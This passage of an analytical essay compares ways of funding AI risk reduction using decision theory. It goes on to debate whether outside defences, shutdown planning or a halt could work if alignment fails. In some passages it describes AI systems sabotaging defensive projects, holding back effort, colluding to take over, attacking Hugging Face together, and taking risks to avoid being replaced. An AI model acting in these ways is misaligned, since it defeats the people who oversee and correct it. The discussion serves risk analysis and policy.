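According to *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), a summary of work at the US research organisation RAND, disputes like this tend to end badly. Either the parties argue about projections and decide nothing, or they settle on one forecast and adopt a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

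### Rules that do without agreed probabilities

Decision theory offers several alternatives to expected value. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) set out the standard ones in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, as part of an argument about whether machines will draw better conclusions than people from incomplete data. They write w(c, s) for how well option c does in state s, measured here by the points of risk it removes.

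Under any of the rules, the funder first discards dominated options. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A programme that removed 1.5, 1 and 1 points would drop out because the split beats it in every state. None of the three options in the table is dominated, so the funder needs a rule for choosing among them.

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, compares the options by their worst results:

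max over c of [ min over s of w(c, s) ]

The worst results are 0.2 for alignment, 0.5 for hardening and 1.2 for the split, so under maximin the funder splits the money. The rule ignores how much an option might gain. Even if alignment research removed 30 points in the tractable state, the funder would still reject it because its worst result is 0.2. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, says maximin decisions are often too conservative.

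Leonard Savage made a similar complaint about Wald's pessimism in 1951 and proposed minimax regret instead. Regret is the gap between what an option achieves in a state and what the best option would have achieved there. The funder picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

min over c of { max over s of [ max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ] }

where d runs over all the options. The table gives the regrets in the example.

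| Option | Alignment tractable | Alignment hard | Misuse dominant | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on alignment | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All on hardening | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Split | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Splitting the money is again the best option, because whichever state turns out to be true, the funder gives up at most 1 point compared with the best choice for that state. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for choosing policies, reports that theorists have used the minimax approach more than any other since a 2004 paper by Manski, but that regret is hard to interpret concretely. In this example the meaning is fairly clear, since regret is the risk that the funder could have removed but didn't.

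Whether hardening or alignment has the larger maximum regret also depends on the units. In points, hardening's is larger (2.5 against 1.8). As a share of the best achievable result, alignment's is larger, because alignment forgoes 90% of that result in the misuse state, while hardening forgoes 83% in the tractable state. The split forgoes at most 35%.

Robust satisficing starts from a standard of what is good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as looking for the option that produces a satisfactory outcome under the widest set of circumstances. In symbols, the funder sets a threshold t and maximises

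μ{ s : w(c, s) ≥ t }

where μ measures the size of a set of states. With a threshold of 1 point, the split is good enough in all three states, hardening in two and alignment in one. At 1.5 points hardening comes first, and at 2.5 alignment is the only option that ever passes. The funder no longer has to defend a probability but does have to defend a threshold.

Decision theory does not determine which rule to use. Dominitz and Manski treat the choice of rule as a matter of the decision maker's preferences, like the choice of what to value.

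### Robust decision making, step by step

Researchers at RAND developed a procedure called robust decision making around 2000, which Lempert and colleagues describe in four steps. The people involved in a decision first agree on their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about. Analysts then run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time. Next they search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. Finally, the group weighs the trade-offs between plans, and if someone thinks of a better plan, the analysts test that too.

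The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, went through this process after adopting a 25-year plan in 2005 that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The analysts had varied six quantities, but high costs appeared only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by 10% or more, noticeably less of it seeped into the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water supplies more than expected. The agency's managers could then discuss that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

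RAND's study of terrorism insurance shows how much a single assumption can matter. In 2007 Congress was debating a federal guarantee for insurers, which it later renewed. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had both concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee would save taxpayers money.

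Nobody can forecast the ratio of misuse risk to loss-of-control risk, just as nobody can forecast how generous a future Congress will be. An analysis of AI levers modeled on RAND's would vary that ratio, the share of risk each lever removes, and each lever's chance of backfiring, then report which combinations of values make each budget fail.

Climate economics has a full-scale example. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 versions of a climate-economy model from published parts, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in every version. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that is best on average when all versions have equal weight.

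This is because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. When one mistake is much worse than the other, minimax regret can lead to a choice near an extreme rather than a compromise like the split.

Rennels and colleagues could draw on decades of published models of warming and its costs, but no comparable body of models exists for AI levers. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies and explains why it would suit them, but does not carry out such an analysis.

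### Low-regret plans for AI

Several recent AI strategies use the language of robustness. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which comes from RAND itself, addresses a race between states towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. It argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as it can, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. The goal is close to that of robust decision making, but the strategy was inspired by how the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. RAND's summary of the strategy mentions no model runs or regret figures. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), by another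 RAND author, does vary the cost of AI accidents across several scenarios, and uses the results to argue for resilience.

IFP, the US think tank Institute for Progress, made 23 recommendations in 2026 for a future in which AI companies automate their own research. Each recommendation had to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It does little or nothing to slow the spread of existing AI.
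- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not set up a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls measures that pass these tests "low-regret". The tests are qualitative, and the case for each measure rests on argument rather than a regret score.

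"Low-regret" in this sense is narrower than regret in Savage's sense. The cost criterion limits the regret of having acted for nothing, but not the regret of having done too little, which was the larger danger in the climate study. A tiny programme that removed 0.1 points of risk in every state at almost no cost would qualify as low-regret. But if the funder in the example chose it instead of the other options, the funder's maximum regret would be 2.9 points, the highest of any option. Cheap measures like this are worth adding to a budget, but knowing that a measure is low-regret doesn't help a funder decide how to divide the budget.

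In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, looks for measures that help, or at least do no harm, under many different views of the problem, and then for the most neglected of those. His eleven priorities, which he does not score, include alignment and control research, better security at AI companies and defences against engineered pandemics. He bases the list on points of agreement among the people he most respects in the field, so someone who trusts different people might produce a different list. He also warns that every intervention "could easily make things worse rather than better".

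The three strategies overlap on resilience but not on chip controls. Seven of IFP's 23 recommendations, the largest group, aim to extend the US lead in AI, partly through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Todd prefers not to take sides in a zero-sum contest, and his list omits export controls. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is not meant to win the race. Whether a chip control counts as a safe bet therefore depends on whether rivalry between states is itself one of the main dangers, and robust methods were supposed to work without settling that kind of disagreement.

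None of the three aims to rank alignment research against the other levers. Todd recommends both alignment and biosecurity. IFP makes a recommendation on biosecurity but none devoted to alignment research, which it supports through other measures, such as subsidised computing power for alignment teams.

### Objections to robust choice

If a funder uses minimax regret, adding an option that nobody will choose can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes strict worldwide licensing of DNA synthesis, which would remove 4 points of risk if misuse is dominant and nothing otherwise. The best result in the misuse state rises from 2 to 4. The maximum regrets are now 3.8 for alignment, 3.0 for licensing, 2.7 for the split and 2.5 for hardening. Hardening had the highest maximum regret before and now has the lowest, although its effects are the same. An advocate who understood the rule could exploit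 this flaw, which maximin and expected value don't have.

One reply is that the new proposal adds real information, because if licensing is feasible, a funder who forgoes it does give up 4 points in the misuse state. That defence works only for feasible options, so an analysis should exclude fanciful ones and show how the choice changes when a doubtful one is left out.

The list of states matters as much. Suppose the funder adds a state in which alignment is very tractable, with 6 points for alignment, 3.5 for the split and 0.5 for hardening. The split's maximum regret rises to 2.5 while alignment's stays at 1.8, so the funder should now put everything into alignment. Dominitz and Manski accept that the chosen action can vary markedly with the states listed. They warn against claiming unfounded certainty by listing too few states and against ignoring credible evidence by listing too many,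 but they have no formula for the right number.

The dispute about probabilities partly becomes a dispute about which states to include. That dispute is easier to settle, because people who cannot agree on whether a state has a 10% or a 40% chance may still agree that it is plausible.

Another objection is that robust choices can be mediocre in every state, and the split is not the best option in any of the three. By choosing it, the optimist about alignment gives up 0.24 points of expected risk reduction in exchange for protection against being wrong. That is less than the 0.35 points the optimist's colleague would lose by going along with alignment.

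The case for splitting also depends on the size of the donor. If returns did not diminish, an even split would remove 1.75, 1.0 and 1.1 points. Whatever the probabilities, at least one pure option would have an expected value at least as high as the split's. The split would still have the lowest maximum regret of the three options, at 1.25. A small donor faces roughly constant returns because its grant barely changes them in either field. Such a donor would split the grant only to limit regret, and could do more by checking which field other funders have neglected.

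Robust satisficing raises a different worry, which the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine in *Tough enough?* To say that an option is good enough in "most" states, a funder has to measure how large a group of states is, and counting each state once amounts to giving them equal probabilities. If the funder split the tractable state into one with fast AI progress and one with slow progress, alignment would go from meeting a 1-point threshold in one state out of three to meeting it in two out of four. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that analysts who count probability assignments instead of states may avoid this problem, because a measure over assignments is not a probability if no single assignment is correct. They doubt that this will persuade everyone, and they see no similar solution for counting states, since exactly one state is true.

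They are more positive about the "good enough" part, which they defend by analogy with elections. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with subsidies to a carbon tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the subsidy and each voter names one favourite, the subsidy votes may split 30–30, and the plain tax wins with 40%. Letting voters approve every option they find acceptable mostly prevents this. Similarly, if we count only the top-ranked lever under each plausible set of probabilities, listing DNA screening, masks and clean air separately could put alignment research first simply because it is listed as one item.

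There is little evidence that any of these methods improve long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the methods are recent and that most of the consequences of long-term policies have yet to occur.

### When the sign of an effect is unknown

Every entry in the example is positive, so the funder knows that each option helps and is unsure only by how much. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers whether we can know that an action does more good than harm. She begins with the fact that any action has countless unforeseeable effects. Helping someone across the road changes which people meet and which children they conceive, and so could lead to the birth of a dictator a century later.

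She calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. For every story in which helping leads to the dictator's birth, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, so the two cancel out in expectation. The Effective Altruism Forum post *consequentialism and cluelessness* agrees that such baseless speculation gives no compelling reason to revise an estimate.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one action to be systematically better than those of another, real reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is distributing bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably changes population size for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and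 they aren't symmetrical in the way the stories about the dictator are.

Alignment research fits this pattern, because it may also help attackers and, if Sempere is right, its community may have contributed to the race between AI companies. Chip controls may slow a rival down or push it to build its own chip industry. Physical measures such as air filters don't escape the problem by working directly, since bednets have the same problem and are about as direct as aid gets.

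One response is to pick the probabilities that seem most reasonable and maximise expected value anyway. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but she also explores an alternative in which a person keeps a set of probability assignments because the evidence doesn't favour any one of them. The example has two assignments, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option beats it on every assignment. This rules out hardening, because the split beats it on both, but permits either alignment or the split. Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option beats it on any assignment, and in this example no option passes.

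The problem is smaller here than it is for Greaves, who has to consider all consequences for all time. A funder who wants to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next few decades can ignore effects on the population in the year 3000. The doubts about effects on attackers and racing remain, because those effects would occur in those decades.

Unawareness, the failure to think of a relevant state, option or outcome, is an even worse problem, because nobody can add a row or column to the table for something they have not thought of. Robust decision making reduces the problem by generating many futures and inviting new plans, but cannot eliminate it. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that an option that does well in every known scenario is also more likely to avoid disaster in unknown ones, but they are not sure that they endorse it.

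### Paying to find out

Research can reduce some of the disagreement, and the example shows how much that could help. Suppose the colleague with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 could learn the true state before spending anything. The colleague would choose alignment in the tractable state and hardening in the other two, and would remove 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.15 points on average. Without the information, the best option removes 1.48 points on average, so the information adds 0.67, nearly half of what the budget achieves without it.

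All of that value comes from learning whether alignment is tractable. Research has value for a decision only if some possible result would change it, and hardening is the best choice under both hard alignment and dominant misuse, so finding out which of those two is true adds nothing.

The optimist would gain 0.56 points from the same discovery, so the two can agree to pay for a test of tractability while still disagreeing about which lever to fund.

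Real tests are less reliable, and their value falls quickly as their accuracy drops. For the colleague, a test that is right 80% of the time is worth about 0.32 points, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth only about 0.04. Waiting also reduces the benefit of acting. If the delay cut every figure in the table by a fifth, a perfect test would still be worth 0.24 points, but the 80% test would leave the colleague slightly worse off than acting at once.

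### Plans with triggers

A funder can avoid some of the drawbacks of waiting by acting now and deciding in advance what would justify a change of course. The Californian water agency did this. RAND tested a version of the 2005 plan that kept the same early investments but added a check every five years. If the gap between projected supply and demand had passed a set threshold, the agency would take corrective action. This cut the number of high-cost cases from about 120 to about 30. The agency eventually chose an adaptive plan with extra water recycling and storage, which failed in 25 cases. A fixed plan with every improvement from the start would have done even better, but it was the hardest to carry out.

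An adaptive plan for AI would need checks much more often than every five years. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months, which means about eight doublings in five years.

It would also need observations that distinguish one state from another, and thresholds that people act on. Todd argues for agreeing on red lines in advance because people quickly get used to capabilities that would have alarmed them two years earlier. Mengesha warns that badly set triggers can raise false alarms, which damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, or miss real problems and let harm build up unnoticed. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their if-then plans before a crisis, possibly backed by bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was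 met.

A trigger is useful only if the planned response is ready when the trigger is met. A government can stockpile masks, but it can't assemble a field of researchers in a month. Fist and colleagues give the example of technology that would let rival states check how each other's AI chips are being used. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on it. Without this technology, a trigger for an international limit on AI development would achieve little. A funder with an adaptive plan therefore has to pay early for whatever takes longest to build, including a pool of alignment researchers, even if it currently expects to rely on something else.

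## Arguments over whether other defences can work if alignment fails

In the threshold formula, c is the share of loss-of-control risk that biosecurity hardening removes. The invented example assumed that hardening removes 1% of loss-of-control risk and 20% of misuse risk, while alignment work removes 5% of loss-of-control risk. If outside defences are useless against a capable hostile system, c is zero and the threshold rises only from 0.2 to 0.25. If they work well enough to raise c to 5%, the threshold falls to zero, and hardening removes more risk than alignment however small the danger of misuse is. The dispute over c therefore matters most to people who think that nearly all the danger comes from loss of control. For example, if misuse accounts for 0.5 points of risk and loss of control for 8, hardening removes more risk than alignment once c passes 3.75%.

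### The case that defence can hold

Much of the argument about c concerns one scenario. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has an ending in which a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in mid-2030. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the AI would be unlikely to win so easily. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he reasons, the second strongest can fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors.

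He would combine several measures against biological weapons. Cleaner air, through ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light, might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and strengthening the airways' immune defences might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these estimates give an eighteenfold cut, near the top of his range of ten to twenty. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold cut would just about stop measles from spreading, but a tenfold cut would not. The figures are guesses that only trials could confirm, and multiplying them assumes each measure works as well when the others are in place.

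Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most experts in the field about defending against hacking. He argues that an attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug-finder would have an advantage for a while, but that once everyone has such tools, developers can find bugs before releasing software, prove critical code correct and isolate it from the rest. He adds that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI cannot produce secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

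A hostile AI might not need to break the defences if it could talk people out of building them. Buterin proposes countering this with a more fragmented media landscape and personal AI assistants that run on the user's device and serve only that user. A Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone is an early example of such an assistant. He accepts that few people would have these assistants in time, but it might be enough if politicians, officials and programmers had them.

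Collective defences of this kind depend on three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, including protection against pathogens and drones. The AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to mount a defence. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not be met, depending on what governments choose in the next few years.

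He thinks defences could help even if a biological war with an AI remained extremely dangerous, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if there were a good chance that its attack would partly fail. He also supports alignment work and slowing AI down, but he objects to building one dominant AI and relying on its alignment, because nothing would be left to stop it if it turned out to be hostile.

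### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong with his replies. His main objection is that the second-strongest AI would not be on humanity's side. He imagines that the leading companies buy up, partner with or crush their rivals in 2028, so that almost all new technology comes from the misaligned systems of one American and one Chinese company. Those systems could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop them, and people would struggle to tell this from an ordinary disagreement about priorities.

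Kokotajlo also argues that good defences would not win a war. Even if France's power grid withstood every hacking attempt, France would still face an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. But he accepts that countermeasures could prevent a quick and total victory, that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, and that slower AI progress would leave more room for defence.

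In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Abram Demski doubts that showing particular weapons wouldn't work proves much, because a superintelligent attacker would probably find a better method than any that people can think of. This objection applies to every list of defences, and no experiment could rule it out. But each defence can still help, since an attacker that loses its best option may have to use one that is slower or more likely to fail.

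Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said he had not read the essay but commented on the broader hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI as long as progress is gradual. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even Covid-19 did not lead to the closure of laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to massive investment in defences.

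Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, thinks sabotage would be riskier for an AI than Kokotajlo suggests. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI to stop holding back. In reply, Kokotajlo compared this to outside experts listing ten good ways for OpenAI to limit its own power. Even if OpenAI did none of them, he argued, people would not agree that this proved bad intent.

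Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, thought this comparison understated how much influence a company's staff has over its AI. He argued that pressure for such reforms from the US government and most of civil society would have a substantial effect on OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded the point for a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI, but he expected the leaders to trust it and only a few junior employees to worry.

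The participants also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expects alignment work to delay a careful company by more than that. Davidson replied that a takeover and the defences against it both require physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month delay seems manageable. If he is right, it may be enough for one company to solve alignment, which is a reason not to merge all AI projects into one.

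Finnveden is less hopeful if every leading AI is misaligned, because the systems might overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would not make a deal with people instead. One group of AIs could expose the others for a reward, and promises backed by courts are more credible than promises from a system that is breaking the law to seize power. Finnveden favours offering such deals. But he thinks there is less than a 50% chance that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

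### The premises that decide it

The two sides can hold very different values of c while agreeing about how well filters work. Let q be the share of loss-of-control risk that lies in situations where outside defences could make a difference, and h the share of that risk which the money removes. Then

c = q × h

If h is 10%, the original 1% value for c implies a q of 10%. Hardening matches alignment on loss-of-control risk alone only if q reaches 50%. Kokotajlo would choose a low q and Buterin a much higher one, although neither gives a figure.

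The value of q depends partly on how many leading AIs there are and whether any of them is aligned. If five systems each had an independent 20% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one was aligned would be 67%. Demski points out that companies train their systems with similar methods and data. If the systems therefore share the same flaws, the chance stays close to 20%, however many companies there are. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence for this worry, since one of them cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But they all came from OpenAI, so the case provides little evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

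The size of the lead and the speed of progress matter through timing. Suppose the hostile system needs T months to build up the physical means for an attack, while a friendly rival is k months behind and needs B months to install the defences. The defences arrive in time only if

k + B < T

With a lag of 6 months and an installation time of 18 months, defenders need two years in total, so they succeed if the attacker needs three years but fail if it needs one. Faster progress shortens both the installation time and the attacker's time, so it doesn't clearly favour either side. But it makes the lag matter more, because six months is half of a one-year race and only a sixth of a three-year race.

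Filters and stockpiles avoid this race if people put them in place before such systems exist. Defences built that early don't depend on a friendly AI, and a hostile one cannot sabotage their design. The objection that an attacker would use other means still applies to them, and so does Yudkowsky's complaint that people rarely build defences in advance. If nobody else will pay for early defences, a funder's money makes more difference, but the reasons nobody pays may also make the project hard to carry out.

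### Patching software in a hurry

In autumn 2026 the software industry had to strengthen its defences quickly because AI was finding flaws faster. According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as the previous November. Companies install emergency patches within hours, often without full testing, and the patches change components that everything else depends on.

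Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault halted flights nationwide for more than four hours. The NSA outage has the clearest link to patching. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the US director of national intelligence as saying that some systems did "not come back up" after patches for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a language that runs websites around the world. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix it had begun to install in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack caused them.

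The episode gives partial support to both sides. Defenders got powerful AI tools and used them on a large scale, as Buterin predicted. But they found the flaws after the software was already running around the world, so they had to repair live systems under pressure. Experts also disagree about who benefits more. In the Reuters report in The Straits Times, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says AI is more valuable to defenders than to attackers. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

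A rushed defence can also cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent, which the threshold formula leaves out. Defenders can limit this harm by choosing which vulnerabilities to patch urgently. Of the 100,000 vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. A defender who could identify those in advance would need far fewer emergency patches, though a superhuman attacker might exploit vulnerabilities that human criminals ignore.

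### Preparing to shut a system down

Other defences would help people regain control of AI after losing it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides such incidents into those where recovery is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. He wants to move as many as possible from the second group to the first. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic permit from equipment under human control. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no hacker can bypass. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, so their designers would not have to outthink a superintelligence. They offer less protection against an AI that persuades the person at the controls.

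For incidents that remain recoverable, he distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, from deliberate resistance by an AI. Automatic circuit breakers like those in stock markets suit accidents. Deliberate resistance calls for increasingly disruptive measures that leaders authorise one by one. The mildest disrupt no more than a single data centre, the next cut networks and groups of data centres, and the most severe shut down power and industrial production, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Authorities would also have to eliminate the hostile system before restoring services, since hidden copies might otherwise start up again.

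Gruetzemacher claims that preparing society for a shutdown would make leaders more willing to order one. The logic is simple if a shutdown would work. It is worthwhile when

p × D > K

where p is the probability that the threat is real, D is the harm it would cause and K is the harm from the shutdown itself. If K is a fifth of D, leaders should act once they are more than 20% sure. Food reserves and backup power that halve K lower that bar to 10%. He supports the claim with this kind of reasoning, not with cases in which preparation changed a leader's decision. A lower bar would also lead to more shutdowns over false alarms.

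He expects preparation to deter hostile systems too, because a credible threat of shutdown makes a takeover harder to plan. But he recognises that a system may take large risks if it knows its developer will soon replace it, and deterrence then has little effect. This is also a problem for Buterin's argument.

Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically easier than pausing AI development or solving alignment. That is plausible for circuit breakers and food reserves, and he notes that no state has yet acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. It is less plausible for the escalating shutdowns, which he admits are politically difficult to prepare. His framework also leaves out how to detect an incident and how countries would coordinate their response, and a purely national plan would fail against a system that has spread across borders.

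### Necessary is not the same as best at the margin

Some people would put alignment first whatever the value of c. They argue that if the world ever builds superhuman AI, more and more people will eventually be able to build it. If nobody knows how to align it, many will profit from running systems that don't care whether humans survive, and no filter or law can contain these systems forever. On this view, nothing can replace alignment. Kokotajlo similarly says that misalignment may be tolerable in weaker AIs but not in the most powerful ones.

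Even if all of this is true, it does not follow that the next dollar should go to alignment. The argument concerns alignment work as a whole, whereas a funder decides about a small addition to it. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe requires two things. Researchers must find a way to align powerful AI, which has probability A. Developers must then use it, and nobody may cause a catastrophe by other means, which together have probability B. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is

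A × B

Success requires both A and B. If A is 60% and B is 30%, raising A by one percentage point adds 0.3 points to the chance of success, while raising B by one point adds 0.6. Work on B is then the better choice unless raising A by one point takes less than half the resources needed to raise B by one point.

Biological research is similar. Engineers know how to build laboratories that contain the most dangerous viruses, but this doesn't help when researchers handle those viruses in less secure ones. Inventing secure laboratories was still worthwhile, but the next improvement may have to come from making people use them.

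The argument from necessity has force when A is very low. If A is 2%, a one-point rise in B adds only 0.02 points, so better institutions accomplish little unless they also prevent people from building dangerous systems. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal's Mila laboratory, draws that conclusion, arguing that other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. But he considers an international ban on more powerful AI the most urgent action, and he thinks other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

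### Alignment may not be sufficient

The opposite argument holds that much of the danger would remain even if alignment succeeded. Großmann argues that alignment has no stable definition, that nobody can guarantee it, and that it would not be enough. He says it has no stable definition because people's values conflict and change, partly in response to AI. He supports the second claim with proofs that no general procedure can certify the behaviour of a sufficiently powerful system in every situation. Such proofs concern the worst case, so they do not show that ordinary systems will fail. He replies that even very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times.

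His third claim, which matters most for comparing technical and non-technical measures, is that a group of aligned AI systems will not necessarily behave well. In one study he cites, organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethics, although all the models had the same ethical training. He acknowledges that such studies do not establish that the individual agents were fully aligned. The same problem arises when groups of agents deal with companies and governments.

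*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could end in catastrophe without any rebellion. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI does the work better, companies that keep people in charge lose to those that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and rich companies can use their money to shape laws and opinions in favour of replacing more people. People might remain wealthy for a time while losing influence. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford basic goods.

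People could still live on shares in the AI economy or on payments funded by taxing it, as long as the state protected their property and payments. But the state would no longer depend on their work, and people who lived on the payments would have nothing to fall back on if the payments stopped.

The main dispute is whether aligned AI would help people notice and stop gradual disempowerment. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that this risk is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also thinks that leaving decisions to aligned AI could be a good outcome, since people are often selfish and incompetent. One of the gradual disempowerment paper's co-authors, in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective problems. States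 in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to reach a settlement, because the diplomats would use cleverer threats and commitments. The co-author is unsure, and says it depends on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

Direct evidence is limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, suggests a possible early stage of disempowerment in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even though the teams' output reflects human values less well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A society in serious decline might not be able to keep building better AI.

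If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the case for institutional redesign is strengthened more than the case for other non-technical measures. Air filters do nothing about a slow loss of human influence, and an emergency shutdown is hard to use when there is no single moment of crisis. But Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this loss. Showing that alignment is necessary but insufficient therefore doesn't establish whether alignment or another measure would reduce risk more with additional funding.

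### The case for a halt

People who doubt both alignment and outside defences often conclude that the world should stop building more powerful AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, makes this case. It distinguishes a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades, from an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to impose a Halt. Governments could build the Off Switch now and decide later whether to use it, and it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

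They compare this path with three others. In a US National Project, the American government races to build superhuman AI and control its development worldwide. Light-Touch continues today's loose regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt rival projects. The table gives their ratings.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
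|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The paper's ratings are judgements of what each scenario would be like, and they don't include how likely it is to come about. A Halt rates well partly because it is rated as if countries had agreed to it and were obeying it, although the paper lists "difficult to implement" among a Halt's drawbacks.

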